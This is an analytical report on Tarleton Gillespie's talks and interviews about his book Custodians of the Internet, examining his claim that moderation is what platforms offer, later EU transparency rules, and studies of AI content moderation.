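# Tarleton Gillespie's public talks and interviews on Custodians of the Internet

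## The book's central claim and where Gillespie presented it

Tarleton Gillespie is a communication scholar who studies how internet companies govern what people say on their services. Gillespie works at Microsoft Research, holds an affiliated post at Cornell University, co-founded the academic blog Culture Digitally and wrote an earlier book on copyright, *Wired Shut* (2007). Microsoft owns LinkedIn, one of the platforms Gillespie writes about. *Custodians of the Internet*, which Yale University Press published in June 2018, draws on interviews with moderators, creators and users. The book is about content moderation, which means setting rules about what users may post and enforcing them by removing posts, filtering them from some people's view or suspending accounts. Gillespie uses "platform" to mean a service such as Facebook, YouTube or Reddit that hosts, organises and circulates what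 its users post, mostly without having made or commissioned it. Gillespie argues that moderation is the main thing platform companies offer, although they tended to treat it as housekeeping.

Press interest in content moderation had been building for years. Early coverage, as Gillespie recounts, mostly criticized platforms for individual foolish or hypocritical decisions. It became more serious in 2014, when national newspapers covered Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in gaming, and *Wired* reported on Filipino workers who removed objectionable content from American social media for a few dollars a day. In September 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian journalist's post of "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, and kept deleting it when the newspaper *Aftenposten* and then Norway's prime minister posted it too. Facebook relented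 after more than a week of bad press. Reuters later reported that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph to teach moderators what to remove, so the deletion was not an accident.

During the 2016 US presidential election, false news stories spread widely on Facebook and Twitter, and Russian operatives bought advertisements aimed at voters in battleground states. Gillespie writes that the book began as a study of which photos to delete and which users to suspend, and that the events of 2016 and 2017 made the problem much bigger. By the summer of 2018, moderation was also a partisan dispute. President Trump was accusing Twitter of "shadow-banning" conservatives (hiding their posts without telling them), and Apple, Facebook and YouTube had just banned content from Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind Infowars.

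### The appearances

Gillespie began explaining the argument in public four months before the book came out, and was still doing so in 2020. The main occasions were these:

- 6 February 2018: the technology policy blog Techdirt ran an excerpt from the forthcoming book, Techdirt's *Moderation Is The Commodity*. Santa Clara University had gathered platform companies the week before to discuss how they actually moderate, and Techdirt was publishing essays on the questions they had discussed. The likely readers therefore included people who did this work for a living.
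- 21 April 2018: PBS's *Guardians of the Web* (2018), a 27-minute episode of the public television programme *The Open Mind*, put Gillespie in front of a general audience. Alexander Heffner was the host.
- 6 August 2018: the political scientist Henry Farrell interviewed Gillespie for readers of *The Washington Post*. The interview, Farrell (2018), *Alex Jones was just banned from YouTube, Facebook and iTunes*, took place the week before the bans and came out within a day of them.
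- 4 September 2018: Techdirt published a second essay, Gillespie (2018), *There's A Reason That Misleading Claims Of Bias...*, a reply to Trump's charge that Google rigged its search results.
- September 2018: the research institute Data & Society paired Gillespie with Mike Ananny, who had written a book on press freedom, in a conversation led by the law professor Kate Klonick. It was number 114 in the institute's *Databites* series, under the title "Freedom in Moderation".
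- 30 October 2018: Gillespie spoke at Harvard's centre for the study of the internet, as recorded in the Berkman Klein Center's *Platforms, Content Moderation, & the Hidden Decisions that Shape Social Media*.
- 25 April 2019: Gillespie gave a lunchtime talk at the University of Michigan, free to the public and streamed live. Sandvig (2019), in *LIVE STREAM Tomorrow, 12pm EDT*, invited a mailing list of internet researchers to watch.
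- 16 February 2020: Gillespie was the guest on the hundredth episode of Michael Bossetta's podcast, Social Media and Politics' *Content Moderation and the Politics of Social Media Platforms* (2020). They also went back to "The Politics of Platforms", a 2010 study in which Gillespie had looked at how these companies describe themselves.

Gillespie also gave a talk on *Custodians of the Internet* in a University of Virginia speaker series. He discussed the contradiction between promising an open space and imposing rules on it.

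The thesis was stronger in some venues than in others. The abstract for the Michigan talk, Gillespie's *Ethics and Politics of AI*, frames it as a question: what if moderation is central to what platforms do? Data & Society and the Berkman Klein Center both billed it as the claim that moderation is "essential, definitional, constitutional". The Techdirt essay makes the strongest claim, that moderation is the commodity itself, and also gives the reasons in order.

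### The argument in the Techdirt essay

Gillespie starts by conceding to the companies that moderation is hard. It takes a lot of resources and never stops. People have to draw distinctions that often don't hold up, and nobody has settled what the standards for a global service should be. One failure can cause enough outrage to overshadow a million quiet successes. Users make the job harder by wanting platforms to be hands-off and also to solve every problem perfectly. Still, a few private companies now set the boundaries of acceptable public speech out of public view.

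The Techdirt essay then makes increasingly strong claims. It first says that all platforms moderate, that they have to, and that they tend to disavow moderation while doing it. Few people who have looked at the matter would dispute any of that. The next claim is contentious, and Gillespie says he means it literally: "moderation is the essence of platforms, it is the commodity they offer."

Gillespie first supports this claim by pointing to the labour moderation requires. Thousands of people, from software engineers and corporate lawyers to temporary clickworkers around the world, remove posts, suspend users, write rules and answer complaints, nearly all of it out of public view. Platforms also pass some of the work to users by asking them to flag posts for review. Gillespie thinks flagging changes how a company sees its users. It already sees them as customers, producers, free labour and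 a commodity, and now it must also manage them as amateur editors and police.

Gillespie then imagines a website where any user could post anything, with no rules. Anyone could build one with little skill or money, but it would "in all likelihood" fill up with hate and porn, and people would abandon it. An appealing platform therefore needs some form of moderation, which is a large part of what separates it from the open web. Gillespie hears a promise of moderation in every slogan the companies use, including YouTube's "broadcast yourself" and Mark Zuckerberg's talk of building a global community, because a community can work for everyone only if somebody removes certain things.

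Finally, Gillespie describes moderation as one of three ways platforms handle what people post. They moderate by removing, filtering and suspending; recommend through news feeds, trending lists and personalised suggestions; and curate by choosing what to feature on a front page. Platforms use all three together to "tune" participation until each user gets the "right" feed and the "right" sort of community. The quotation marks around "right" are Gillespie's. The word may mean ethical, legal and healthy, but it also covers whatever raises engagement and advertising revenue and makes data easier to collect.

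If all this holds, Gillespie argues, it makes no sense to treat moderation as a stopgap or as cleanup. Companies that tune public discourse are responsible to the public for how they do it, including to people who never saw the offending post, whatever protection US law gives the companies. The easy way to hold them to that responsibility would be to require more or faster moderation. Gillespie wants them to share both the work and the judgment with the public, and to be custodians in the sense of guardians rather than cleaners.

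### Is moderation the product?

The labour point is the weakest. (From here on, the objections are this report's analysis unless attributed to a named person.) A large moderation workforce shows that moderation is expensive and that the companies can't do without it, but it doesn't show that moderation is what they offer. An airline also spends heavily on maintenance and would soon have no passengers without it, but passengers pay for a trip.

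Techdirt's own comment section makes an awkward case here. In the discussion under the Techdirt essay, the site's founder, Mike Masnick, explained that readers' votes hide trollish comments and highlight good ones, at thresholds the staff had not changed in many years. Nobody approves comments before they appear, and staff step in mainly to delete the odd post or rescue a legitimate one from the spam filter. This is moderation by any reasonable definition, and Masnick credits it with keeping the comments pretty good. It costs the owner hardly any labour. So moderation can matter a great deal to a product without being much of the work, and the size of the workforce at Facebook is then poor evidence about what Facebook offers. (A small blog is an easy case, admittedly. Its regular readers more or less agree on what a bad comment looks like.)

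The thought experiment is better. Gillespie imagines a site without rules and considers whether anything worth having would be left. One commenter, bhull242, objected that hosting everybody's posts takes many large servers, and that a lack of moderation doesn't necessarily produce a cesspool. The first objection is true of a big site, but Gillespie's imaginary site never gets big. The second is an empirical claim, and Gillespie offers no real site as an example. Another commenter, Christenson, sided with Gillespie and added a point missing from the essay, that even if every comment were good, nobody would have time to read them all, so some selection would have to happen anyway.

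A deeper problem is that the experiment changes two things at once, because a new site without rules also starts without users. People might abandon it because it is vile, or never join because their friends are elsewhere. In the book, Gillespie acknowledges the "acute network effects" of platforms, meaning that people who want to share things go where there are already people to share with. The book also lists platforms that were dead or nearly so by 2018, including Friendster, Orkut, Vine and Yik Yak, and notes that they too faced the challenges of moderation. These platforms declined even though they had rules. A fair version of the experiment would take a platform that already had hundreds of millions of users and remove only the rules.

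Two real cases in the book come a little closer. In 2003 Friendster kept deleting the profile of Tila Tequila, an early online celebrity, over revealing photos. After the fifth deletion Tequila moved to the new site MySpace and brought forty thousand followers along, and MySpace's traffic spiked that day. In 2016 Google, Salesforce and Disney all considered buying Twitter and decided against it, and some of the financial press wondered whether harassment had made the company unsellable. Gillespie reads the first case as a choice between two regimes of moderation, which seems right for Tequila. But the forty thousand were following Tequila, so MySpace's laxer rules were a way of gaining an audience. The Twitter case rests on guesses about why the three companies decided not to buy, but if those guesses are right, it shows moderation affecting the price of a whole company.

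Even a clean result would prove less than Gillespie needs, because a platform has several things it can't do without. Removing the servers, the search box, or everyone else on the site would also remove its value. Gillespie is more careful about this in the book than in the Techdirt essay. In the first chapter, he calls moderation "in many ways" the commodity. In the last, he writes that an appealing platform requires moderation "among other things", a qualifier missing from the essay. With it, he largely concedes that being a necessary ingredient doesn't make moderation the product.

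"Commodity" is also a troublesome word here because it normally means something people pay for, and most users of these platforms pay nothing. Advertisers pay for users' attention and for the data that helps target it. Gillespie knows this. The book describes Twitter as a broker in a multisided market (a business that earns money by bringing different groups together), which connects speakers with listeners and collects user data in return. The essay also lists "commodity" among the things users are to a platform, a few lines after calling moderation the commodity. Gillespie could answer that moderation serves advertisers too, since the book says platforms moderate partly to look presentable to them. That is a good answer, but it makes moderation a way to keep the commodity saleable rather than the commodity itself.

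The three levers make the claim much more defensible if "moderation" covers all three. A user who opens Facebook sees a selection from an enormous number of posts, and the company's contribution is largely the selecting. If that counts as moderation, it is reasonable to say that moderation is what platforms offer. Connections and audience still matter, but a user mostly encounters them through the feed. However, the essay introduces moderation as one of the three levers, so the evidence about clickworkers and rule-free websites concerns removal, while the conclusion is most believable about selection in general.

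Gillespie went back and forth on whether content moderation includes algorithmic selection. In the PBS interview, Gillespie said that it should. The book calls decisions about propriety and decisions about what to promote "inextricably entangled", and adds that the tools for the two are often the same. Yet in the September 2018 essay for Techdirt, Gillespie scolded critics for lumping together search results, trending lists and content moderation, writing that "they are simply different things" because different people manage them in different ways. Both positions can be true, since separate teams can manage separate systems for the same commercial purpose. But a reader who accepts the September essay has less reason to accept that moderation, on its own, is the commodity.

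A more modest claim survives, which is that moderation is one of the few things a platform cannot exist without and that, unlike the presence of a user's friends, the company decides it. This is enough to support Gillespie's practical conclusion. If removing and ranking posts shapes public discussion, then the companies bear some responsibility for the result, whether or not moderation is what they sell.

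Two companies have since run something like the fair version of the experiment, although neither came close to having no rules. X, formerly Twitter, cut its moderation from late 2022, after Elon Musk bought it, and Meta loosened the rules on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025. X's advertisers left in large numbers. MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026), an opinion column, puts its advertising revenue at $367 million for April to June 2026. Twitter had made nearly three times that, $1.076 billion, in its final quarter as a listed company in 2022. X's users largely seem to have accepted the change. Social Media Today reports about 550 million in March 2026, up from 520 million in December 2025, though below the 600 million X had been claiming, and these figures are too recent to show who left in the first year. Moderation wasn't the only thing that changed for advertisers, since Musk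 also swore at them from a stage and sued some of the largest. X's owner blames the latest fall in revenue on a move to a new advertising system. Monitor's *X le še bleda senca Twitterja* (2026) finds this hard to believe, because the finance chief had used the same move to explain growth over the previous quarter. Meta has suffered no visible penalty. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports third-quarter revenue up 26% on the year and daily users up 3%, to 3.64 billion. If users came mainly for the moderation, more of them would probably have left. The numbers fit better with users staying because other people are there, and with advertisers being the customers who object, at least once the lack of moderation is conspicuous enough. Meta's case is weak evidence either way, because its changes were milder than X's and so much else drives its revenue.

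## The Open Mind television interview, April 2018

Alexander Heffner opened the PBS interview by criticizing social media, which he called the "anti-social media complex", and wondered whether its failure to deal with abuse was a "learning curve or downright recklessness". He then read a quotation from Gillespie's book in which Dick Costolo, then Twitter's chief executive, admitted in February 2015 that "we suck at dealing with abuse" and promised to start kicking the culprits off. Heffner said that three years later the problem had exploded and Costolo had lost his job, and he asked whether Gillespie could give viewers any hope.

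Gillespie replied, "Maybe." He said platforms had spent ten years arguing about what belonged on them, over breastfeeding photos, self-harm, harassment and now false news, and it was at least good that the public had noticed.

Heffner next asked about values. He had once asked Biz Stone, a founder of Twitter, whether the company might ever need to impose a "civic consciousness" on its users. As Heffner told it, Stone said that you can't force that on people and have to make them feel they are winning. Heffner took this as proof that Twitter had no moral compass, and as the reason it suited Donald Trump so well.

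Gillespie disagreed, saying that platforms did offer a civic consciousness, but "it just wasn't the one you were looking for." Twitter had proudly called itself the free speech wing of the free speech party. This reflected a belief, inherited from the early web, that if you open a space and don't guide what people say, the good ideas will win. The founders didn't foresee that they were also building a tool for people to manipulate one another. Gillespie called it a misrepresentation to pretend that the space had no guiding philosophy at all.

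This is a better criticism than Heffner's because it gives the companies a position that someone can argue with. It is less convincing as an answer to the charge of recklessness. Later in the interview Gillespie said that the platforms had meant well but had been slow to recognise what their systems made possible. That may be fair for Russian propaganda, but it is hard to reconcile with Costolo, who had acknowledged three years earlier that the harassment problem had gone on for years. Gillespie is blunter in the book, where his explanation is that a business measuring itself by popularity tends to keep troublesome users if it can.

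### Three kinds of moderation problem

Heffner asked how honest information could compete if 90 percent of what circulates is malevolent. Gillespie rejected the proportion, since most of what people share is perfectly legitimate, and said this is part of the difficulty. When Heffner later complained that platforms still remove innocent posts and miss obvious harassment, Gillespie replied that the public swings between accusing them of doing too little and doing too much. He wanted people to consider moderation as a whole, and separated three jobs within it:

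- Clear violations. Somebody tries to turn a discussion space into a porn site, knowing perfectly well that the rules forbid it. The platform only has to find the posts, a game of "whack-a-mole".
- Contested speech. One person finds a post troubling, another doesn't, and another thinks it is great. The platform has to mediate between them.
- Lookalikes. A false headline resembles news, and a bot (an automated account) resembles a citizen with a political opinion. Platforms exist to spread surprising stories and enthusiastic voices, so these posts travel just as the genuine ones do.

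Gillespie thought lookalikes were the hardest for the companies because such posts fit the business model. The distinction is useful because hiring more moderators helps a lot with clear violations, while contested speech needs a decision that people will accept as legitimate, however many moderators there are. But "lookalikes" covers both bots and sincere people who share exaggerated stories. Bots are impostors, and a platform may be able to catch them by how the accounts behave, without judging the opinions they post. The sincere people's posts are contested speech that happens to be popular, and a platform that treats them as fraud will end up punishing people for being wrong.

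### Why false news is a public harm

Gillespie told Heffner that false news differs from harassment, which has a victim who can complain and on whose behalf the platform can act. He said that even if he never saw or forwarded a false headline, its circulation would harm him by damaging the democratic process. He called this a public harm and said that public harms "require governance".

In print, Gillespie takes the idea from the American philosopher John Dewey. The Techdirt essay quotes Dewey's definition of a public as "all those who are affected by the indirect consequences of transactions", provided people think the effects are serious enough to need systematic attention. When one user posts a false story about a candidate and another reads it, those two and the platform are the parties to the transaction. Everyone else who has to live with the election result is affected indirectly.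 They form a public in Dewey's sense and have a claim on the platform, even though they have no offending post to report. Under what the essay calls the "customer service" mindset, a company handles each user's complaint privately, which leaves these people out.

Part of the essay's case rests on worry, though. Gillespie writes of being "troubled by the very fact" that others have seen Russian propaganda. Plenty of lawful speech troubles people who never see it, and a platform that acted on such feelings would have to remove a great deal. Damage to elections is a much better test, but it needs evidence, and Gillespie concedes in the book that it may be impossible to prove that propaganda affected the 2016 result. Dewey's definition shows well who has standing to object, but it doesn't settle how much false news a platform should take down or who should decide.

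### Custodians and guardians

Heffner called the book's title "brilliant, tragically, because they are custodians and not guardians". He evidently took "custodian" to mean a janitor, as it often does in American English.

Gillespie explained that the "custodians" of his title came from an early interview with someone at YouTube who, in his retelling, said, "we wish we could just sweep up and turn the lights off." The book opens with a fuller version, in which a member of YouTube's content policy team tells him that in an ideal world the job would be to turn the lights on and off and sweep the floors, "but there are always the edge cases, that are gray." Without that last remark, the employee sounds more naive than they were, because they knew the job they wished for wasn't the one they had.

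Gillespie said the other meaning is someone whose job is to "manage a space where difficult issues can be contested". He wanted platforms to take on this role. The Techdirt essay had already used Heffner's preferred word, "guardians", for it.

The two men still wanted different kinds of guardian. Heffner's would stand up for decency and keep the bad material out, while Gillespie's would look after a dispute that may never end and let users take part in settling it. Heffner finished the programme by hoping for guardians, and then for "angels", and Gillespie said "I'm with you." He could have objected that angels working in private would be doing what he had called a mistake a few minutes earlier, when he spoke against platforms taking on a stronger role "behind the scenes".

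### Recommendation as moderation

Heffner also asked why we can't go back to the web of the 1990s, when extremists had their own sites but the browsers, Netscape and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, did nothing to promote them. This was the interview's only reference to Microsoft, Gillespie's employer, and it was favourable. Gillespie answered that without platforms people would still be arguing about terrorist recruitment and hate speech in dark corners of the web. But he granted that such material would be harder to reach, because it wouldn't be "showing up in your feed", and that a few organisations now make decisions once spread over a million websites.

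Heffner used YouTube as an example of what a feed can do, citing the writer Zeynep Tufekci's argument that someone who watches a legitimate video there will be offered illegitimate ones next. Gillespie agreed and explained how this happens. YouTube wants people to keep watching because their time is valuable to advertisers and produces data, so its software recommends videos based on what viewers of the same video watched next and what is popular. Good reporting does well on these measures, but so do clickbait and conspiracy theories, because the measures don't account for why people watched. Gillespie concluded that "content moderation" should include this selection as well as deleting posts and suspending users, since he may never see a post that the software doesn't pick.

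Neither man said how often YouTube actually leads viewers astray, and explaining how it can happen doesn't show that it is common. The book has firmer examples of selection being used as moderation. In 2009 more than 57,000 gay- and lesbian-themed books lost their sales rank on Amazon and vanished from its best-seller lists because an employee had mistakenly marked them as "adult". The error revealed that Amazon routinely left adult books out of the ranking, although it still sold them. Gillespie also reports that Twitter kept profane hashtags out of its trending topics but left the tweets up. In both cases a company made a judgment about decency and applied it through what looked like a plain measure of popularity. Most ranking involves no such judgment, so it seems too strong to call all of it moderation.

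Reddit has the opposite problem to YouTube, because its software brings strangers to a community instead of bringing strange material to people. Reddit leaves much of its moderation to the people who run each group, and they can set stricter rules than the company's. This works well until a post becomes popular enough to reach Reddit's front page. Then, in Gillespie's example, a hundred strangers turn up who never agreed to the group's norms. The posts themselves may not break any rules, so removing them wouldn't help much, and Reddit has to change the ranking instead. Gillespie added that leaving everything to the groups had also failed in a simpler way, when one group willingly distributed stolen nude photographs of celebrities and Reddit eventually had to overrule it.

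In the half-hour interview, Gillespie spoke of the platforms' "offer" and never called moderation a "commodity", although the Techdirt essay had just made that its main claim. He called recommendation "a fundamental part of their offer" and said the platforms had originally offered to stay hands-off, bring people interesting things and moderate without bothering anyone about it. He said the public had since rejected this offer and now held the companies to "a kind of implicit contract" that differs from their terms of service. The rest of the interview is about responsibility and governance.

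The new vocabulary avoids the awkward question of who is buying. But an implicit contract has no agreed terms, and its supposed parties want incompatible things. Gillespie accepts in the book that the contract will never bind a platform in court and expects public opinion to enforce it, but the users who stayed on X after it cut its moderation have done little to enforce the contract.

### Opening up the data on advertising and flags

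Gillespie made the interview's one concrete proposal after Heffner said that anonymity was the platforms' business model, since they had sold advertisements to buyers later linked to intelligence services. Gillespie replied that more moderators would help, but that the structure mattered more. He said companies had spent ten years getting better at putting things in front of people and had neglected the early web's other promise, that users could see how the system worked. He wanted to be able to hover over any advertisement, political or not, and "find out exactly where they sent it". He also wanted platforms to publish the data from users' flags and to go well beyond a yearly count of removals.

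In the book, Gillespie describes how a post flagged by many unconnected people could carry a warning before any moderator reached it. Users could also subscribe to "collective lenses", his term for filters built from other people's labels. One person might hide every video that more than a certain number of users had marked as violent, and another might rely on a fact-checking organisation's filter for disputed news.

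Knowing an advertisement's audience could expose a campaign that promised different things to different groups, or one aimed at voters in a few battleground states. It wouldn't establish who the buyer was, which was Heffner's complaint, unless the platform also checked, and it wouldn't stop false stories that people spread for free. Organised groups can also abuse flags. If flags alone could trigger a warning label, a few hundred determined people could put one on an opponent's post. Gillespie's condition that the flaggers be unconnected is a sensible defence, but people who coordinate elsewhere can look unconnected.

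Neither man raised the issue of privacy. Gillespie said, "That data belongs to us," but much of it is about other people. If an advertisement went to a small group chosen for an illness or a religion, publishing "exactly" where it went could expose the people in that group. Naming those who flag posts would invite retaliation, especially against people already facing harassment. Publishing only totals and broad categories would avoid most of these harms, but would leave out some of the detail Gillespie wanted.

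By late 2026 the European Union had partly adopted the advertising half of the proposal. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Act puts the heaviest duties on services that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month. These services must keep public databases of the advertisements they carry. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reports that some of the information in X's database was wrong and that the database's faults kept researchers from studying the risks of advertising there. The fine, imposed in December 2025, also covered misleading blue checkmarks and obstacles to researchers' access to data. X has since promised better search, fuller information and access for software. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the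 plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the EU's advisory board had judged it insufficient.

Reddit joined the list of very large platforms only in August 2026. Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Reddit's advertising duties begin at the end of December. In November the European Commission was still collecting evidence for guidelines on making these databases effective, The Brussels Times reports in *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Act has not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from doing harm.

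A separate EU law comes close to the hover-over idea, but only for political advertisements. The European Commission explains that since 10 October 2025 these must carry a label and indicate who paid for them, what they cost and which audience the advertiser targeted. Meta called the requirements unworkable and stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU that month, as it announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google also withdrew and deleted seven years of European political advertising history, which AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) describes as a blow to transparency.

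Political advertisements kept running on Facebook after Meta banned them. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* cites a Hungarian study of 181 advertisements that 14 candidates of the then ruling party, Fidesz, placed there in January 2026. Meta classified 19 as political and removed them, and the other 162 ran. A platform that doesn't recognise an advertisement as political doesn't have to disclose its cost or audience, and Liberties (2026), a civil liberties group that monitored the Hungarian campaign, found that transparency had declined since the bans. These findings make Gillespie's aside about wanting every advertisement included, "not just political ads", seem the most important part of the proposal. If the rule covered all advertisements, nobody would have a reason to disguise political ones, and a company could avoid the rule only by giving up advertising.

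Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public EU database. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion of these entries from eight platforms, covering the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Gillespie himself uses an election as an example of where public harm occurs, so this was a fair test of whether publishing the data helps. They found no significant change in what platforms reported doing around the vote, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database's structure had hidden a change.

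Most entries in the database cite only a breach of the platform's terms, according to earlier research discussed in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) recounts that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the entries are also limited by privacy, since the database must exclude personal data.

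The database also records decisions rather than flags, so a rejected complaint leaves no entry. For flagging itself, EU law instead requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations that specialise in finding it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) proposes more detailed rules for them. Giving these reports priority may well get illegal posts removed sooner, but it doesn't show users what others have flagged, which they would need for Gillespie's collective lenses.

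## The Washington Post interview on Alex Jones, August 2018

Farrell interviewed Gillespie just after Facebook had suspended Alex Jones from his personal account for 30 days. Jones had spent years telling his Infowars audience that the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax. Gillespie explained why platforms had tolerated Jones, but by the time the interview ran, Apple, Facebook and YouTube had banned his content.

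### Jones and the assumption of good faith

Gillespie thought Jones was a hard case for companies that want to discourage conspiracy theories but also want to carry political argument and reward whatever is popular. He called Jones "the perfect exploiter of platforms that want to distribute all sides". The companies distributed all sides because they believed everyone was taking part in good faith, which Gillespie said was no longer true.

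He added that "if it weren't Alex Jones, it would be someone else", and that platforms run on different principles would have had a different weak point. The claim is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because any later provocateur seems to confirm it. Even if it's true, banning Jones could still have mattered, because the next person might have been less talented or less cruel, and Jones in particular was hurting the Sandy Hook families.

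The families also make Jones an odd example for Gillespie's lesson that for public speech that matters "there are no right answers". That may be true of Jones's political ranting, but whether the shooting happened is a question of fact. Families sued Jones for defamation and won. According to CBS News' *Texas court slashes $50 million judgment against Infowars' Alex Jones*, a Texas appeals court has since cut one judgment of about $50 million to $1.5 million, but a Connecticut judgment of $1.4 billion still stands.

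Twitter waited another month before banning Jones, and under Musk it reinstated him in December 2023. The satirical newspaper *The Onion* has taken over Infowars and relaunched it with the comedian Tim Heidecker as host. In *InfoWars is finally back, but not quite as you remember it*, St. Clair (2026) found the satire barely distinguishable from Jones.

### Deciding and finding

Farrell asked how companies decide what to moderate. Gillespie answered that it is hard both to decide what counts as objectionable and to find it among so many posts. Most big platforms took a "customer service" approach, in which users flagged posts, clickworkers reviewed them and a small policy team made the hardest decisions.

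The biggest companies were also rushing to build software that could find porn and hate before users did. Gillespie said that software can quickly pick out images that might contain nudity, but is "not so good at making subtle distinctions, understanding context, weighing competing values". People can be subtler, but they need much more time to do the job well and are prone to error, bias and inconsistency.

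Some invented numbers illustrate how much scale matters. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day and judges 99.9 percent of them correctly. It still makes a million mistakes a day. If 1 percent of posts break the rules, and the platform is equally accurate on good and bad posts, it misses 10,000 of the 10 million bad posts and wrongly removes 990,000 good ones. Nearly all the mistakes affect people who did nothing wrong, because there are so many more of them.

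A billion posts is a reasonable assumption, as Gillespie cites a 2012 report that Facebook users were already sharing 2.5 billion items a day. The assumed accuracy is generous, because the best nudity detector he describes in the book wrongly flagged one in twenty innocent images. The illustration also assumes that every post has a correct answer, which Gillespie doubts.

### Three imperfect solutions

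In the book, Gillespie describes three imperfect ways of finding bad posts. One is editorial review, in which somebody checks everything before it appears. Apple does this for iPhone apps, and can manage it because it receives hundreds of submissions a day rather than hundreds of thousands. Editorial review can keep bad material from ever appearing, but it tends to spread into matters of taste and politics. In 2010 the press reported that Apple had rejected an app by Mark Fiore, who had just won a Pulitzer Prize for political cartoons, because it ridiculed public figures. Apple changed its mind after the coverage.

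Flagging relies on users to find objectionable content after it is published. This divides an enormous task among millions of people, but a flag gives very little information about why someone objected. In 2014 a single user reported several hundred Facebook accounts, many belonging to drag queens who used their stage names, and Facebook began suspending them. Its staff didn't notice the pattern among the several hundred thousand fake-name reports they handled each week. The accounts did break Facebook's real-name rule as it then stood, so better detection of false reports wouldn't have helped. The drag queens needed a different rule, and Facebook clarified its rule after two weeks of bad press.

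Automated detection works best on material that people have already judged. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, turns each image into a string of numbers and compares it with a database of known child abuse images. New material is much harder to detect. Software of the time had to be trained on large collections of posts that people had already labelled, so it reproduced the labellers' blind spots and coped badly with new slang. It also detected measurable substitutes for the real target, such as bare skin instead of pornography. Gillespie worried that a company might then ban all nudity because that was what its software could detect.

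Flagging and detection mostly just find posts. Somebody still has to judge them, so deciding what counts as objectionable is as hard as before.

### Moderation by language models

Gillespie returned to the subject in a 2020 article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*. He observed that AI seems like the perfect response when platforms need human judgments but don't want humans to have to make them. Even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, he wrote, "it is not clear that we should." In the book he had said that such decisions should not be automated "and perhaps cannot be". He was wise to emphasize whether platforms should automate them, because his doubt that they could has held up much less well.

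Platforms can now moderate posts by giving a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, their written policy instead of training a model on thousands of labelled posts. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using large language models for a "second opinion", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, Bluesky's own mix of software and human moderators flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12 percent of the harmful ones. Google's Gemini 3.5, with Bluesky's policy in its instructions, caught 67 percent, but only 55 percent of the posts it flagged were harmful. Models given only short definitions of the banned categories flagged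 far too many posts, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number. Applying such rules and exceptions requires the kind of subtle distinction that Gillespie said software made badly.

The same results show why overall accuracy is a poor measure. The researchers judged only 2.7 percent of the random posts harmful, so a program that flagged nothing would be about 97 percent accurate. Their percentages imply, roughly, that Bluesky's system and Gemini each made a little over 20 mistakes per 1,000 posts. All of Bluesky's mistakes were missed harmful posts, while more than half of Gemini's were false alarms. Someone who mainly wants harmful posts found would therefore much prefer Gemini, while someone who mainly fears wrongful removals would prefer Bluesky's system. At a billion posts a day, Gemini would wrongly flag well over ten million.

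Using these models at scale still costs money, too. Running the 4,000 posts through Gemini with the full policy cost about $49, or roughly $12 million for a billion posts. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored somewhat lower and handled about 49 posts a minute, so a billion posts a day would take some 14,000 copies of the researchers' setup. A company of Meta's size could afford this, and would probably save money by sending only doubtful posts to the expensive model.

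Context remains a problem when the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o from 2024, and current models may well do better. But the labellers assumed that the author belonged to the group, and the text of a post often doesn't reveal that to any reader.

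Other disagreements would remain even if the software had all the information about a post. When two of the models in the Bluesky test reached different decisions, Majumdar and colleagues had two people judge which was better. The two judges agreed only modestly more than they would have by chance. In one case, a post crudely insulted Christ and the reader, and one model labelled it as intolerance and the other as rudeness. One judge accepted both labels and the other preferred "intolerance".

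In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers had models label harmful content while playing people of different political ideologies. On one collection of abusive posts, the largest model's agreement score (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.56 between personas with similar ideologies and 0.39 between those with different ones. The gap was smaller for a smaller model of the same family, so if anything the more capable model separated the political camps more. These opinions were role-played, though, and real people may differ less neatly.

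Gillespie described the software of 2018 as fast but clumsy, a description that is now largely out of date. His point about competing values doesn't depend on the software, because even if a better model can apply a rule about hate speech more consistently, someone still has to choose the rule, and people it disadvantages will still object.

### Why the rules look alike

Farrell pointed out that the companies were nonetheless converging on similar rules. Gillespie thought this was probably because they were alike, though he would have liked to believe they were discovering the best rules. The companies shared American cultural norms, early ideals about the web and particular readings of the First Amendment. They were also in the same advertising business, faced the same controversies and tended to "travel in a pack". He said this the week before three of them acted against Jones within about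 a day.

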